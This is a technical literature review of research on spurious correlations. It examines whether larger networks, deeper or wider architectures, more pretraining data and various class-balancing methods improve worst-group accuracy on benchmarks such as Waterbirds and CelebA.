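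Larger pretrained networks performed better on minority groups in two of the four tasks. In the other two, and for every network trained from scratch, size made no clear difference. Later summaries sometimes overstate this result. Maity and colleagues, for example, write that, when groups are not known, overparameterised models trained with ERM "perform better on minority groups".

### Weak points in the design

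Pham and colleagues used the same learning rate, weight penalty and number of passes for all the networks in a series. If a ResNet152 needs a different learning rate from a ResNet18, a shared setting favours one end of the series and could create or hide a trend. In the wide search by Idrissi and co-authors, tuning added 38.6 points to a ResNet50's worst-group accuracy on CelebA. That is about twice the 18.39 gain on Waterbirds, or more if the 18.39 is not in points.

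*the effects of scale on worst-group performance* (2022) is a set of research notes that grew out of a group project at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. The students ran one experiment for each combination of dataset, model, starting weights and training method, and were surprised to find no consistent trends. The notes also report repeated runs with pretrained ResNets and ERM, averaged over 11 random seeds. In these runs, larger networks did not consistently improve worst-group accuracy on CelebA, and there was "a bit of a relationship" between size and accuracy on Waterbirds.

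This matches the Berkeley pattern, although the measure was a ratio of disparity between groups rather than worst-group accuracy. The author suspected that the settings were wrong for a dataset the size of CelebA and planned to tune them next. The rarity of blond hair may also help explain why CelebA showed no gain, since LaBonte and colleagues later found that larger pretrained models generally helped the worst group only when the classes were suitably balanced.

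The range of widths was also narrow. On the 2020 experiment's scale, the ResNet18 series ran from 16 to 64, whereas the best reweighted network in that experiment had a width of 1.

Even the narrowest of these ResNet18s has roughly 700,000 parameters, about 150 per image in Waterbirds and four per image in CelebA. By the usual rule of thumb, all of them are past the interpolation threshold, so this series compares only overparameterised networks. The reruns of the 2020 designs included smaller models, but their "width" on Waterbirds was again the number of random features.

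The ResNet series also doesn't isolate depth, because the networks larger than ResNet34 have many more channels. The comparison behind the 18.39% therefore combines more layers with wider ones. Larger VGG networks add layers without adding channels, and their worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds also rose with size. This is the best evidence that depth alone can help a pretrained network.

The ERM baselines are also hard to reconcile with other reports. The 39.47% on Waterbirds is about 20 points below the 60.0% that a ResNet50 reached in 2019 with ordinary settings. On the hair-colour task, the baseline is instead higher, at 58.41% against 41.1%. Different networks may explain part of this, but the gaps between two laboratories' versions of "ordinary training" are as large as the effect of size. A low starting point also leaves more room for a larger model to improve.

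The same table compares ERM with group DRO, which scores 84.6% on Waterbirds. Pham and colleagues took that figure from the 2019 paper instead of running group DRO themselves, so the 45-point gap between the methods includes differences between the laboratories. Their advice to use group DRO when group labels are available is reasonable, but this comparison exaggerates the gain.

### Do wide and deep networks learn different things?

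There is little direct evidence on whether widening a network affects worst-group accuracy differently from deepening it. Pham and colleagues varied both width and depth but did not compare a wide network with a deep one of the same size. The best controlled comparison of wide and deep networks measured ordinary accuracy on data without a deliberate misleading cue.

Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020), in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, trained ResNets of many shapes on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. A 14-layer network got 92.0% on CIFAR-10. Doubling its width raised this to 94.1%, and quadrupling its depth to 56 layers instead raised it to 94.2%. On CIFAR-100, the wider network got 72.9% and the deeper one got 73.3%. Both changes multiply the number of parameters by about four, so at this size, adding parameters through width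 or depth gave almost the same average accuracy.

Nguyen and colleagues trained 100 copies of a 62-layer network and 100 copies of a 14-layer network twice as wide, each from different random weights. The two sets had statistically indistinguishable average accuracy, but they differed in which images they got right far more than two sets of 100 copies of the 62-layer network did. Making a network wider or deeper raised its average accuracy but also made it less likely to get some images right.

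"Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?" compared two ImageNet networks, one with a wider third stage and one with a deeper third stage. Their accuracy differed significantly on 419 of the 1,000 classes, where chance would produce about 50. Three of the five classes on which the wide network had the largest advantage were scenes (seashore, library and bookshop). Across the 68 classes of structures and geological formations, the wide network's accuracy was 74.9% and the deep network's was 74.6%. Across the 62 classes of consumer goods, the deep network was ahead, with 72.4% to 72.1%. Both got 81.6% on the 118 dog classes.

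This 0.3-point advantage is too small to explain much of the failure on Waterbirds, where the misleading cue is a scene and the failures on waterbirds on land run to tens of points. A network that is better at recognising seashores might also rely on them more, but it could recognise a background without using it to name the bird.

Nguyen and colleagues also found that both wide and deep networks develop what they call a *block structure* when they are large relative to their training set. In a block structure, many neighbouring layers have nearly the same output, because one direction of variation dominates them all and passes from layer to layer. The structure appeared when the researchers increased either width or depth, and also when they kept the network the same and reduced the training data. They could remove some of the layers inside the block with little loss of accuracy.

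Waterbirds has less than a tenth as many training images as CIFAR-10. If the same thing happens on Waterbirds, many layers in a ResNet152 trained from scratch might contribute very little, which would help explain the flat curves. Nobody in these studies has checked this, or whether the dominant direction represents the image background.

The missing experiment would take little compute. The 62-layer network and the wide 14-layer one are already matched for accuracy. Training both from scratch on data with a misleading cue, and tuning the settings separately for each, would show whether their different mistakes fall on different groups.

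### Depth in a controlled simulation

In one simulation, width and depth do have different effects, and depth makes things worse. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separate a feature's *predictivity*, which is how often it points to the right label, from its *availability*, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input.

They gave each example a core feature $z_c$, which points to the right label 90% of the time, and a spurious feature $z_s$, which does so 85% of the time. The input is 100 numbers, made by adding the two features along random directions $w_c$ and $w_s$:

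$$x = \alpha_s w_s z_s + \alpha_c w_c z_c$$

The αs set how available each feature is. In the experiment on network size, $\alpha_s$ is 64 times $\alpha_c$, so the spurious feature is much larger in the input than the core feature. It is also slightly less reliable. The two features are correlated within each class. The best possible classifier uses both, and gives the core feature about two and a half times as much weight as the spurious one.

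The researchers then tested each trained network on a grid of 900 points covering the possible combinations of the two features, including those in which they disagree. They scored its reliance on the spurious feature from −1 (it follows only the core feature) to 1 (it follows only the spurious one). Subtracting the score of the best possible classifier gives the network's *shortcut bias*:

$$\text{bias} = \text{reliance}_{\text{model}} - \text{reliance}_{\text{optimal}}$$

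Hermann and colleagues trained fully connected networks of various widths and depths on 3,200 examples. The bias increased with depth, but they report no effect of width.

This differs from the mechanism that Sagawa and colleagues proposed for the 2020 results, because these inputs have no noise features to help a large model memorise the exceptions. Each input is 100 numbers long but encodes only two quantities. The risk here comes from the scale of the cue, as in the linear models of Holstege and co-authors, which got worse with more noise features. Without noise features, the linear models of Hermann and colleagues were nearly unbiased, and the bias appeared when they added a hidden layer with a nonlinear activation function.

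Their theory explains the role of the nonlinearity, but not that of depth. For a very wide network with one hidden layer and the ReLU activation function, which sets negative values to zero, they derive that the output is more sensitive to whichever of two features has the larger product $a_i\mu_i$, where $a_i$ is the feature's availability and $\mu_i$ increases with its predictivity. In the experiment on size, the product is about 50 times as large for the spurious feature. A linear network is equally sensitive to both features. Because the derivation assumes a single hidden layer and near-infinite width, it doesn't predict the effect of adding layers or widening a small network.

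Depth increased reliance on the cue in the simulation but did no harm in the Berkeley experiments. Several things could explain this difference. The simulated networks are small (one of the companion experiments used a depth of 2 and a width of 128), while the shallowest ResNet in the Berkeley experiments had 18 layers, and the effect may level off well before that depth. ResNets also have connections that skip over layers, which make added layers easier to train. Finally, the simulation made the spurious feature 64 times as large as the core one, an extreme case chosen because it produces a bias. The simulation is good evidence that depth can increase reliance on a cue, but weak evidence that it does so in the image networks people use.

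### Where in the network the cue takes hold

Depth could also matter because early and late layers play different roles. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, study this without changing the size of any network. They divide each network into six blocks and train one copy on a clean dataset, in which the cue does not predict the label, and another on a skewed dataset, in which it nearly always does. The copy trained on skewed data makes more errors on clean test images, and they try to find which blocks are responsible for the increase.

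To find out, they build hybrids. Write $\theta^c$ for the clean network, $\theta^s$ for the skewed one and $\theta^{c,A}$ for a hybrid that shares its early blocks with the clean network but trains its later blocks, $A$, on skewed data. If er is the error rate on clean test images, the increase splits into two parts:

$$\text{er}(\theta^s) - \text{er}(\theta^c) = \big[\text{er}(\theta^s) - \text{er}(\theta^{c,A})\big] + \big[\text{er}(\theta^{c,A}) - \text{er}(\theta^c)\big]$$

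The two networks in the first bracket differ only in their early blocks, since the later blocks of both learned from skewed data. The bracket therefore measures how much the early blocks lead the rest of the network to use the cue, which the researchers call *spurious feature encoding*. The opposite hybrid keeps the early blocks of the skewed network and trains the rest on clean data. Its extra errors compared with the clean network measure *core feature forgetting*, the useful information that the early blocks have lost.

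Tsoy and Konstantinov trained the clean network and its hybrid side by side, so that the later blocks adapted to the early ones as they changed. They used versions of CIFAR-10, Waterbirds and CelebA and four architectures, including a ResNet18 and a small vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. In the fine-tuned models, no single block accounted for the whole increase in errors. Shallow layers contributed to the errors mostly by encoding the spurious feature, and deep layers mostly by forgetting core features.

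This suggests that adding layers near the input could have a different effect from adding them near the output, and a single number for depth does not distinguish the two. The larger ResNets add most of their extra layers in the third of four stages, so the Berkeley series tested only one way of going deeper. Tsoy and Konstantinov also found that the dataset and the architecture explained 87.0% of the variation in where the encoding took place, so the effect of extra layers on worst-group accuracy may well depend on them too.

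## Does pretraining remove the harm from size, or does the training objective?

In 2020, Sagawa and colleagues found that larger models did worse on rare groups when trained with reweighting. In 2021, Pham and colleagues found no such harm, but they fine-tuned all the weights of pretrained networks and used ordinary training (ERM). Either difference could explain the better results, and the two studies can't show which one does, because neither fine-tuned a whole pretrained network with reweighting.

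### Which combinations researchers have tested

The effect of model size seems to depend on whether the weights start out random or pretrained, whether training is plain, reweighted or subsampled, and whether the model is large enough to interpolate. The table shows what happened to worst-group accuracy under each combination. The frozen ResNet18 from the 2020 Waterbirds experiment has its own rows because only its classifier was trained.

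| Starting weights | Model size | ERM | Reweighted | Subsampled | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Below the threshold | Poor | Best results | Rises with size | Sagawa and colleagues |
| Random | Past the threshold | Poor or flat | Falls | Rises with size | Sagawa and colleagues; Pham and colleagues (ERM only) |
| Pretrained ResNet18, frozen | Below the threshold | Poor | Best results | Rises with size | Sagawa and colleagues |
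| Pretrained ResNet18, frozen | Past the threshold | Poor | Falls | Rises with size | Sagawa and colleagues |
| Pretrained, fine-tuned | Below the threshold | Rises on MultiNLI | Classes only | Classes only | LaBonte and colleagues |
| Pretrained, fine-tuned | Past the threshold | Results differ | Classes only | Classes only | Pham and colleagues (ERM only); LaBonte and colleagues |

"Classes only" means that the researchers balanced the classes but not the groups, which is a much weaker correction. On CelebA, balancing the classes raises the share of blond men in the training objective from 0.9% to 2.9%, while reweighting by group, as in 2020, raises it to 25%. So nobody in these studies has fine-tuned pretrained networks of increasing size with the objective that caused the harm in 2020.

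Larger size hurt worst-group accuracy in the 2020 networks under group reweighting, which gives every group, and therefore every class, the same weight. Balance alone therefore can't be what makes size helpful, and how balance is achieved must also matter. This is easy to miss because LaBonte and colleagues describe the 2020 networks as trained with "class-imbalanced ERM", which would mean that those networks lacked balance and that adding it later solved the problem.

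### Fine-tuning larger models with balanced classes

The experiments by LaBonte and colleagues belong in the bottom two rows of the table. On Waterbirds and CelebA, they fine-tuned six sizes of ConvNeXt-V2, from 3.4 to 87.7 million parameters, and three sizes of Swin Transformer, an image network that processes a picture in patches, from 29 to 88 million. On CivilComments and MultiNLI, they fine-tuned five sizes of BERT, starting at 4.4 million. The size of the largest BERT is given as 101 million parameters in their text but 109 million in their list of models.

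They trained every model without early stopping so that any overfitting would show, with 100 passes through Waterbirds and 20 through each of the other datasets. On CelebA, this was about three times the usual number of training steps. All the models had the same initial learning rate and weight penalty, and each result is an average of three runs.

With suitable class-balancing, larger models generally had higher worst-group accuracy. The gains reached 12 points among models that interpolated and 40 points among models that did not. With unequal classes or an unsuitable balancing method, worst-group accuracy stayed flat or fell as the models grew, and the effect was most severe on CivilComments. The Swin series showed the same pattern as ConvNeXt-V2.

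Worst-group accuracy kept improving well past the interpolation threshold on Waterbirds and CelebA, but fell slightly past it on CivilComments. The threshold is approximate, since the researchers place it at the model size where at least one of the three runs without balancing got every training example right. On CelebA, not all three runs reached that point. Balancing by discarding examples leaves only about 48,500 of CelebA's 162,770 photographs, so a model trained on that subset probably crosses the threshold at a smaller size.

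The 40-point figure is less impressive than it sounds because it probably comes from BERT on language tasks, where the smallest model has two layers and performs poorly overall. A model that becomes much better at interpreting sentence pairs will improve on every group, whether or not it relies less on negation words.

BERT did not interpolate MultiNLI at any size, and LaBonte and colleagues credit this for much of the gain there. But the largest BERT came close. Its average training loss was roughly 0.01, and a misclassified example has a loss of at least ln 2 (about 0.69), so the model misclassified at most about 1.4% of the training set, or some 3,000 sentence pairs. The smallest group, entailments with a negation word, has 1,521 examples, so those errors could include all of that group or none of it.

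Pham and colleagues also trained BERT on MultiNLI for 20 passes, but with a learning rate five times as high, and report that their models reached a training accuracy at or near 100%. Whether BERT interpolates this dataset may depend as much on the training settings as on the complexity of the language.

### The ResNets again, with balanced classes

LaBonte and colleagues also reran the Berkeley experiment on pretrained ResNets, using their own training settings, and compared runs with and without class-balancing. On Waterbirds, balancing made the trend with size much more favourable, whether they trained the whole network or only its final layer. They conclude that the 2021 results may have been too pessimistic about large models.

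On CelebA, balancing the classes raised worst-group accuracy a lot at every model size but did not change the trend, so size still didn't help. ConvNeXt-V2 models did improve with size on the same photographs, so the family of network mattered as well. The two families differ in architecture and in pretraining method. ConvNeXt-V2's designers developed it together with masked autoencoding, in which a network learns by filling in hidden parts of an image. Either difference could be responsible, and the rerun doesn't show which.

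### Why the method of balancing matters

The three ways of balancing classes give the same proportions on average, but they led to very different models. Upsampling draws examples from the rare class more often, and upweighting gives those examples more weight in the loss. With either method, worst-group accuracy on CelebA and CivilComments fell during training until it was no better than without balancing. These benchmarks have the most uneven classes, at 5.7 to 1 and 7.9 to 1, compared with 3.3 to 1 on Waterbirds.

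LaBonte and colleagues believe that the models overfit blond men, the smallest group in the rare class. Upsampling draws each photograph of a blond man 5.7 times as often as each photograph of a non-blond person, and over a long training run the network can memorise the 1,387 photographs of blond men instead of learning what blond hair looks like on a man.

The 2020 theory predicts much the same outcome, since reweighted training reaches the same solution as ERM once a model fits every example. It is unclear how literally to take this. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) retrained the final layers of fine-tuned networks and measured each one's distance from the max-margin classifier, the end point in the theory. The layers had still not reached it after ten times the usual number of steps.

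Discarding data works better than upsampling on CelebA, where it keeps all 1,387 blond men and cuts the non-blond men from 66,874 to about 11,700. The training set then has about 8 non-blond men for each blond one instead of 48, so "man, therefore not blond" is a much worse rule. Upsampling repeats the blond men but keeps all 66,874 examples that support the rule.

Theory also supports discarding data in other settings. Chaudhuri and colleagues, as summarised in *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), show that the tails of the data, where rare examples lie, strongly affect the worst-group accuracy of max-margin classifiers. When the data have such tails, training on a smaller balanced set beats ERM on the full one.

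On Waterbirds, however, discarding data hurts. It cuts the landbirds on water, a small group within the common class, to about 56, while all 1,057 waterbirds on water remain. Landbirds then make up 5% of the pictures with a water background, down from 15%, so a water background becomes a stronger cue for waterbirds, which is the wrong class for those landbirds. CelebA doesn't have this problem because its common class, people who aren't blond, is split almost evenly between women and men.

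The *mixture method* of LaBonte and colleagues discards some of the common class to reduce the imbalance, then upsamples the rare class until the classes are balanced. On CivilComments the best ratio after discarding was 3 to 1, which keeps all 30,515 toxic comments and about 91,500 of the 238,523 others, so each toxic comment is drawn three times as often. The model trains on more of the common class than it would with discarding alone, and repeats the rare class less than it would with upsampling alone.

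| Dataset | Best method | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Mixture, 2 to 1 | 81.1% |
| CelebA | Discarding | 74.1% |
| CivilComments | Mixture, 3 to 1 | 77.6% |

On Waterbirds, the mixture is only 1.2 points ahead of upsampling. On CelebA, it reduces the collapse but doesn't beat discarding. The researchers chose the method and the ratio using held-out data with group labels, which a developer often won't have. Choosing by worst-*class* accuracy, which needs no group labels, led to the same choices on all three datasets.

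"Suitable balancing" means whichever method did best on a given dataset when tested on ConvNeXt-V2 Base or BERT Base, the largest model in each series. That method may suit the smaller models less well, which would bias the scaling curve in favour of larger models.

The collapse also depends on training without early stopping. Idrissi and co-authors got good results from upsampling on the same benchmarks after tuning their settings with group labels, and LaBonte and colleagues agree that well-tuned early stopping seems to reduce the damage. Some of the harm attributed to size under upsampling may therefore come from long training, which a developer could avoid without using a smaller model.

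Hill and colleagues found that retraining only the final layer can repair the damage. They took a ResNet50 that had done very poorly on CelebA under upweighting, replaced its final layer, and trained the new layer on held-out photographs with balanced classes. Its worst-group accuracy rose to within one standard deviation of the best class-balanced model. The held-out set, half of the validation data, contains only about 90 blond men. The network must still have been computing features that identify blond hair on men, and the fault lay mostly in how its final layer combined them.

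### Differences in spread between groups

Balanced classes do not bring the groups level, and LaBonte and colleagues looked for a remaining difference in the features that the final layer receives. For each group they computed how much the features vary in the direction where they vary most, which is the largest eigenvalue $\lambda_1$ of the group's covariance matrix. They then compared the minority and majority groups within each class *y*:

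$$\rho^{(y)} = \frac{\lambda_1(\text{minority group in } y)}{\lambda_1(\text{majority group in } y)}$$

Rare groups are more spread out than common ones with the same label, which probably makes it harder for one boundary to classify all their examples correctly. The ratio of rare-group spread to common-group spread was at least 1 for every class on every dataset, except in one run on CelebA.

The class with the largest ratio also had the largest accuracy gap between its groups in 9 of 12 runs, compared with the five or six expected by chance. This evidence is suggestive but weak, because the 12 runs cover only four datasets. The researchers measured only one size of each network, a ConvNeXt-V2 with 15 million parameters and a BERT with 28.8 million, so the result doesn't show whether the difference in spread shrinks as models grow.

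### What pretraining contributes on its own

Pretraining alone does not remove the harm. Reweighted models built on a frozen pretrained ResNet18 got worse as they grew, and fully fine-tuned models either did not improve with size or got worse when the balancing method was wrong. Size can also help without pretraining, as it did for the 2020 networks trained on subsampled CelebA.

A comparison between studies also suggests that balancing the groups raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA more than pretraining and a much larger network did together. A 2020 ResNet10 with no pretraining, trained on data subsampled to balance the groups, reached 84.9%. The best result in LaBonte and colleagues' balancing experiments was 74.1%, from a pretrained network with 87.7 million parameters and balanced classes. The gap of about 11 points is only a rough guide, because the training settings differ in many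 ways.

Pretraining seems to determine how much a larger model improves worst-group accuracy. In the Berkeley experiments, ERM models improved with size on two tasks, but only when pretrained. The final-layer results on Waterbirds suggest why. When LaBonte and colleagues trained only the final layers of their ResNets, the larger networks still did better on the worst group once the classes were balanced, so they must have learned better features from ImageNet. In the 2020 Waterbirds experiment, models of every size used the same ResNet18 features, so a larger model could memorise more but had no new features for recognising birds.

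Better features could also change which rule a model learns when it interpolates. In the 2020 account, a model follows the cue when that leaves fewer examples to memorise. On Waterbirds, the background doesn't match the label in 5% of the training images. The share is the same in each class, so class-balancing doesn't change it. A model should therefore follow the background unless it can tell the birds apart with less than 5% error.

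The best small model on the frozen ResNet18 got only 82.3% of its worst group's training images right, so the birds themselves were probably too hard for it. A large modern network may well have an error rate below 5%, in which case learning the bird takes less memorisation than learning the background. If so, pretraining moves the point at which size starts to hurt, and a stronger spurious cue or a harder task would bring the harm back. LaBonte and colleagues make a similar suggestion, that the ratio of spurious to core information may be benign on Waterbirds and CelebA, but nobody has measured that ratio.

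The number of memorised examples does not explain the results on CivilComments, the dataset where worst-group accuracy fell past the threshold. About 38% of its comments contradict the cue, so a model that relied on mentions of identity would have to memorise over 100,000 exceptions. By that account, increasing model size should not reduce worst-group accuracy. Overfitting to a rare class is a more likely cause of the fall, since the best balancing method still repeats each toxic comment.

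Vision-language models, which learn from images paired with captions, make it possible to study the effect of size after pretraining alone. They can classify a photograph by checking which of several descriptions fits it best, so they need no fine-tuning or balancing. In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 of these models, with between 63 million and 3.6 billion parameters.

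The researchers found 11 sets of models that differed only in network size, giving 26 comparisons between a smaller and a larger model. They used the CelebA and UrbanCars datasets. UrbanCars consists of composite pictures in which both the background and a second object, such as a cow or a traffic light, suggest the wrong type of car.

| Test | Average change with size | Larger model better | Larger model worse |
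|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, average accuracy | +2.63 points | 25 | at most 1 |
| CelebA, worst-group accuracy | −0.56 points | at most 10 | 16 |
| UrbanCars, worst-group accuracy | −4.22 points | 12 | 13 |

Larger models almost always had higher average accuracy, but they were no more reliable on the worst group. On UrbanCars, worst-group accuracy rose about as often as it fell with size, but the average change was negative because the drops were larger. These models never trained on the benchmarks, so any misleading cue they use comes from web captions, and this is a different test from fine-tuning on skewed data. The results still count against the idea that a larger pretrained network is more robust simply because it is larger. Across all 194 models, size is correlated with higher worst-group accuracy on CelebA (a rank correlation of 0.48), but larger models also tend to have different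 training data, and the advantage disappears when the data stay the same.

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have varied model size and balancing together. Hill and colleagues compared all the class-balancing methods, but only with one ResNet50 and one BERT. They also varied group balance, from one minority example for every 20 majority examples to equal numbers, while holding the amount of data constant. Retraining the final layer beat ERM only when the retraining data had better group balance than the original training data, and it did worse when the balance was poorer.

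*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) comes closest to a combined design. In weak-to-strong training, a weaker model labels data and a stronger one learns from those labels. The researchers varied the share of minority examples across many pairs of models. When the weak model had learned from group-balanced data, the strong model's gain over it grew with the share of minority examples in the unlabelled data. When the weak model had learned from skewed data, balancing the unlabelled data shrank the gain. However, the study compares pairs of models rather than a series of sizes.

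The most informative experiment would be to train the ResNet series with group reweighting until every network interpolates, once from pretrained weights and once from random ones. If worst-group accuracy fell with size in both series, the objective would be causing the harm and pretraining would not prevent it. If it fell only in the networks trained from scratch, pretraining would have removed the harm, at least for cues as strong as the backgrounds in Waterbirds.

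## What does more pretraining data add beyond more parameters?

LaBonte and colleagues varied the size of BERT but pretrained every size on the same text. Other researchers have kept the network the same and pretrained it on more data. On Waterbirds, extra photographs usually raised worst-group accuracy by more than extra parameters did, and larger networks often gained the most from the extra photographs. The results are much less encouraging for models that learn from captioned web images, because those images can contain misleading cues of their own.

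### The same network with more photographs

In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?*, Ghosal, Ming and Li (2022) compared networks pretrained on ImageNet-1k, the usual version of ImageNet, with networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k, which has about ten times as many photographs and about 21,000 categories instead of 1,000. They fine-tuned vision transformers (ViTs) and BiT networks, a family of ResNets, on Waterbirds with ERM.

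| Network | Parameters | Worst-group accuracy, ImageNet-1k | Worst-group accuracy, ImageNet-21k | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny | 5.6 million | 41.8% | 71.7% | 29.9 |
| ViT-Small | 21.8 million | 46.7% | 85.5% | 38.8 |
| ViT-Base | 86.1 million | 44.6% | 89.3% | 44.7 |
| BiT ResNet50 | 23.5 million | 63.5% | 75.1% | 11.6 |
| BiT ResNet101 | 42.5 million | 64.9% | 77.5% | 12.6 |
| BiT ResNet50, three times as wide | 211 million | 60.3% | 80.5% | 20.2 |

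With ImageNet-1k pretraining, model size made little difference. ViT-Base has 15 times as many parameters as ViT-Tiny but scored only 2.8 points higher, and tripling the width of the ResNet50 lowered its score by 3.2 points. With ImageNet-21k, the same two changes added 17.6 and 5.4 points. The extra parameters seem to have helped only when there was more pretraining data. This may not be a general rule, since Pham and colleagues found that pretrained ResNets did improve with size on Waterbirds.

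The gains for the ViTs may not come from data alone, because the ImageNet-1k versions are a separately published family, DeiT, trained with different image augmentation. Ghosal and colleagues mention no such difference between the two versions of BiT, so its gains of 12 to 20 points are a safer estimate of the effect of pretraining data. But ImageNet-21k has finer categories as well as more images, and the BiT comparison can't separate their effects.

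ViT-Base relied less on the background after pretraining on ImageNet-21k than after pretraining on the smaller ImageNet-1k. In one test, the same bird was pasted onto a water background and a land background. Among birds it classified correctly, ViT-Base gave both pictures the same label 93.9% of the time after pretraining on ImageNet-21k and 71.9% after ImageNet-1k.

Their other main test, recognising grey hair in CelebA with gender as the spurious attribute, gave much smaller gains. The larger pretraining set added 6.0 points for ViT-Base and 4.4 for ViT-Small. For the three BiT networks, from smallest to largest, the changes were −3.2, −0.4 and +1.5 points. The cue was weaker than in Waterbirds, since about 80% of the grey-haired people in the training data were men. Every network also already scored at least 85% with ImageNet-1k pretraining.

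Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment*, repeated the Waterbirds comparison with a ViT-Base. Under ERM, the model reached 49.4% when pretrained on ImageNet-1k and 69.9% when pretrained on ImageNet-21k. This 20.5-point gain is less than half the gain that Ghosal and colleagues found for a network of the same size. The two teams' ImageNet-21k scores differ by 19 points, almost as much as the gain in the 2025 experiment. Both teams found that the extra data helped, but the size of the gain is very uncertain, and the 2025 scores have no error margins.

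In these experiments, fine-tuning could change every layer. To isolate the contribution of the pretrained features, Mehta, Albiero and colleagues (2022), in *You Only Need a Good Embeddings Extractor to Fix Spurious Correlations*, froze the networks and trained only a linear classifier on their output, again with ERM. They used several architectures pretrained on ImageNet, on SWAG (a much larger collection of photographs labelled only with hashtags), or on SWAG and then ImageNet. RegNetY is a family of convolutional networks, and the number in each model's name is the amount of computation it needs per image.

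| Frozen network | ImageNet | SWAG | SWAG, then ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 65.3% | 74.9% | 77.8% |
| ViT-L/16 | 66.7% | 78.9% | 87.1% |
| RegNetY-16GF | 64.6% | 80.8% | 83.1% |
| RegNetY-32GF | 67.2% | 83.0% | 85.7% |

SWAG pretraining raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 10 to 16 points for the same architecture. Size made little difference among networks pretrained only on ImageNet. The largest RegNetY uses 80 times as much computation as the smallest but scored only 5 points higher, and a network twice the size of the smallest did as well as the largest. Among ResNets, accuracy rose from 61.2% for ResNet18 to 69.7% for ResNet50, then fell to 67.1% for ResNet152.

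The kind of data mattered too. ViT-L/16 gained 12.2 points from the hashtag photographs and another 8.2 from ImageNet, which is far smaller but carefully labeled.

The best frozen network, a very large ViT with both kinds of pretraining, reached 90.1%. Mehta and colleagues point out that this beats the 89.2% of a ResNet50 trained with group DRO, but the ViT is far larger and had far more pretraining. A linear classifier on a frozen ResNet50 reached only 69.7%. Mehta and colleagues also used group labels for the validation images to choose the learning rate and weight penalty.

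### Learning from the exceptions

Research on language models offers an explanation for these gains. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) studied why pretrained models such as BERT did better than earlier models on test sentences written so that a usually reliable cue gives the wrong answer. For example, a sentence that reuses the words of another usually follows from it, but "The pilot thanked the nurse" does not follow from "The nurse thanked the pilot".

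The researchers found that the pretrained models did better because they generalised from the few training examples in which the cue fails. When those examples were scarce, the pretrained models did as badly as models trained from scratch.

On Waterbirds, the common examples would at first make up most of the loss, and a network could reduce it by using the background, the bird or both. Once the network classified those examples confidently, most of the remaining loss would come from the exceptions. Ghosal and colleagues observed this order in a ViT-Small. Its average training loss was close to zero after 20 passes through the data, while its loss on the minority groups took 40 passes to level off.

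The network now has to fit the exceptions, such as the 56 waterbirds on land. It can memorise them one by one or rely more on a trait they share with other waterbirds, such as webbed feet. A network trained from scratch has no feature for webbed feet, and 56 pictures are probably too few to learn one from, so it memorises. A well-pretrained network may already have the feature and need only a small change to its weights to use it. That change also generalises to new waterbirds on land. More pretraining data would help by giving the network more of these features before fine-tuning.

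If this is right, pretraining should stop helping when the training data contain no exceptions. The background and the bird would then fit the training data equally well, so the network would use whichever was easier to read from its pretrained features. Pretraining data should also matter less when exceptions are so common that the cue no longer predicts the label, because training would then favor using the bird even in a modest network.

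Ghosal and colleagues tested part of the first prediction by removing waterbirds on land from the training set until only about five were left. Worst-group accuracy fell steadily for both a ViT-Small and a BiT ResNet50, and the ResNet ended up close to random guessing. Both networks were pretrained on ImageNet-21k, so the experiment shows that even a well-pretrained network needs training examples of birds on atypical backgrounds. Repeating it with the ImageNet-1k versions would show whether the advantage of the larger pretraining set disappears as those examples are removed.

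The results of Ye and colleagues fit the second prediction. After ordinary training, they retrained the final layer of each ViT-Base on half of the Waterbirds validation set, balancing the classes and weighting misclassified images according to the model's uncertainty. Worst-group accuracy rose to 86.4% with ImageNet-1k pretraining and 86.8% with ImageNet-21k. The larger set's advantage shrank from 20.5 points to 0.4.

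In the validation set, half of the birds of each kind are on the background that is unusual for them, so the background doesn't predict the label. The half used for retraining has only about 67 waterbirds on land, compared with 56 in the training set, so the number of such birds probably matters less than whether the background predicts the label. Both networks must already have had features that identify the birds, and the extra pretraining data mainly affected how well ordinary training used them. A ResNet50 pretrained only on ImageNet-1k reached 92.2% after the same retraining, better than either ViT.

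However, models can do well on some groups without any examples of them in the fine-tuning data. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, varied one subgroup's share of that data from 0% to 100% while keeping the total amount fixed. In a chest X-ray task, the model was equally accurate on older patients whether or not it had trained on any. In a skin-image task, it was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when it had not trained on any from that source.

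They explain the difference by how far apart the pretrained model places the subgroups. Let *Z* be the model's internal representation of an image, *Y* the label and *A* the subgroup. Their theorem assumes that, for each label *y*,

$$\text{TV}\big(P(Z \mid Y=y, A=1),\; P(Z \mid Y=y, A=0)\big) \le \varepsilon$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. If ε is small, the last layer receives nearly the same inputs from both subgroups. Changing the mix of subgroups in its training data then can't make much difference to the accuracy on one of them in particular.

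For Waterbirds, this means that a network whose features ignored the background completely wouldn't need examples of waterbirds on land. More pretraining data could in principle bring a network closer to ignoring the background. But the subgroups in these experiments are kinds of patient or image source, so removing one doesn't remove the examples that contradict a cue. The starting model had also trained on a random sample of the same dataset, which included the subgroup. The experiments therefore don't show that a network could do without waterbirds on land.

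### Captioned images from the web

On Waterbirds, the misleading cue comes from the fine-tuning data, and the pretraining data give the network separate evidence about birds. Web images may contain a similar cue, since people mostly photograph ducks on water. More images of the same kind would then strengthen the network's reliance on the cue as well as its knowledge of birds.

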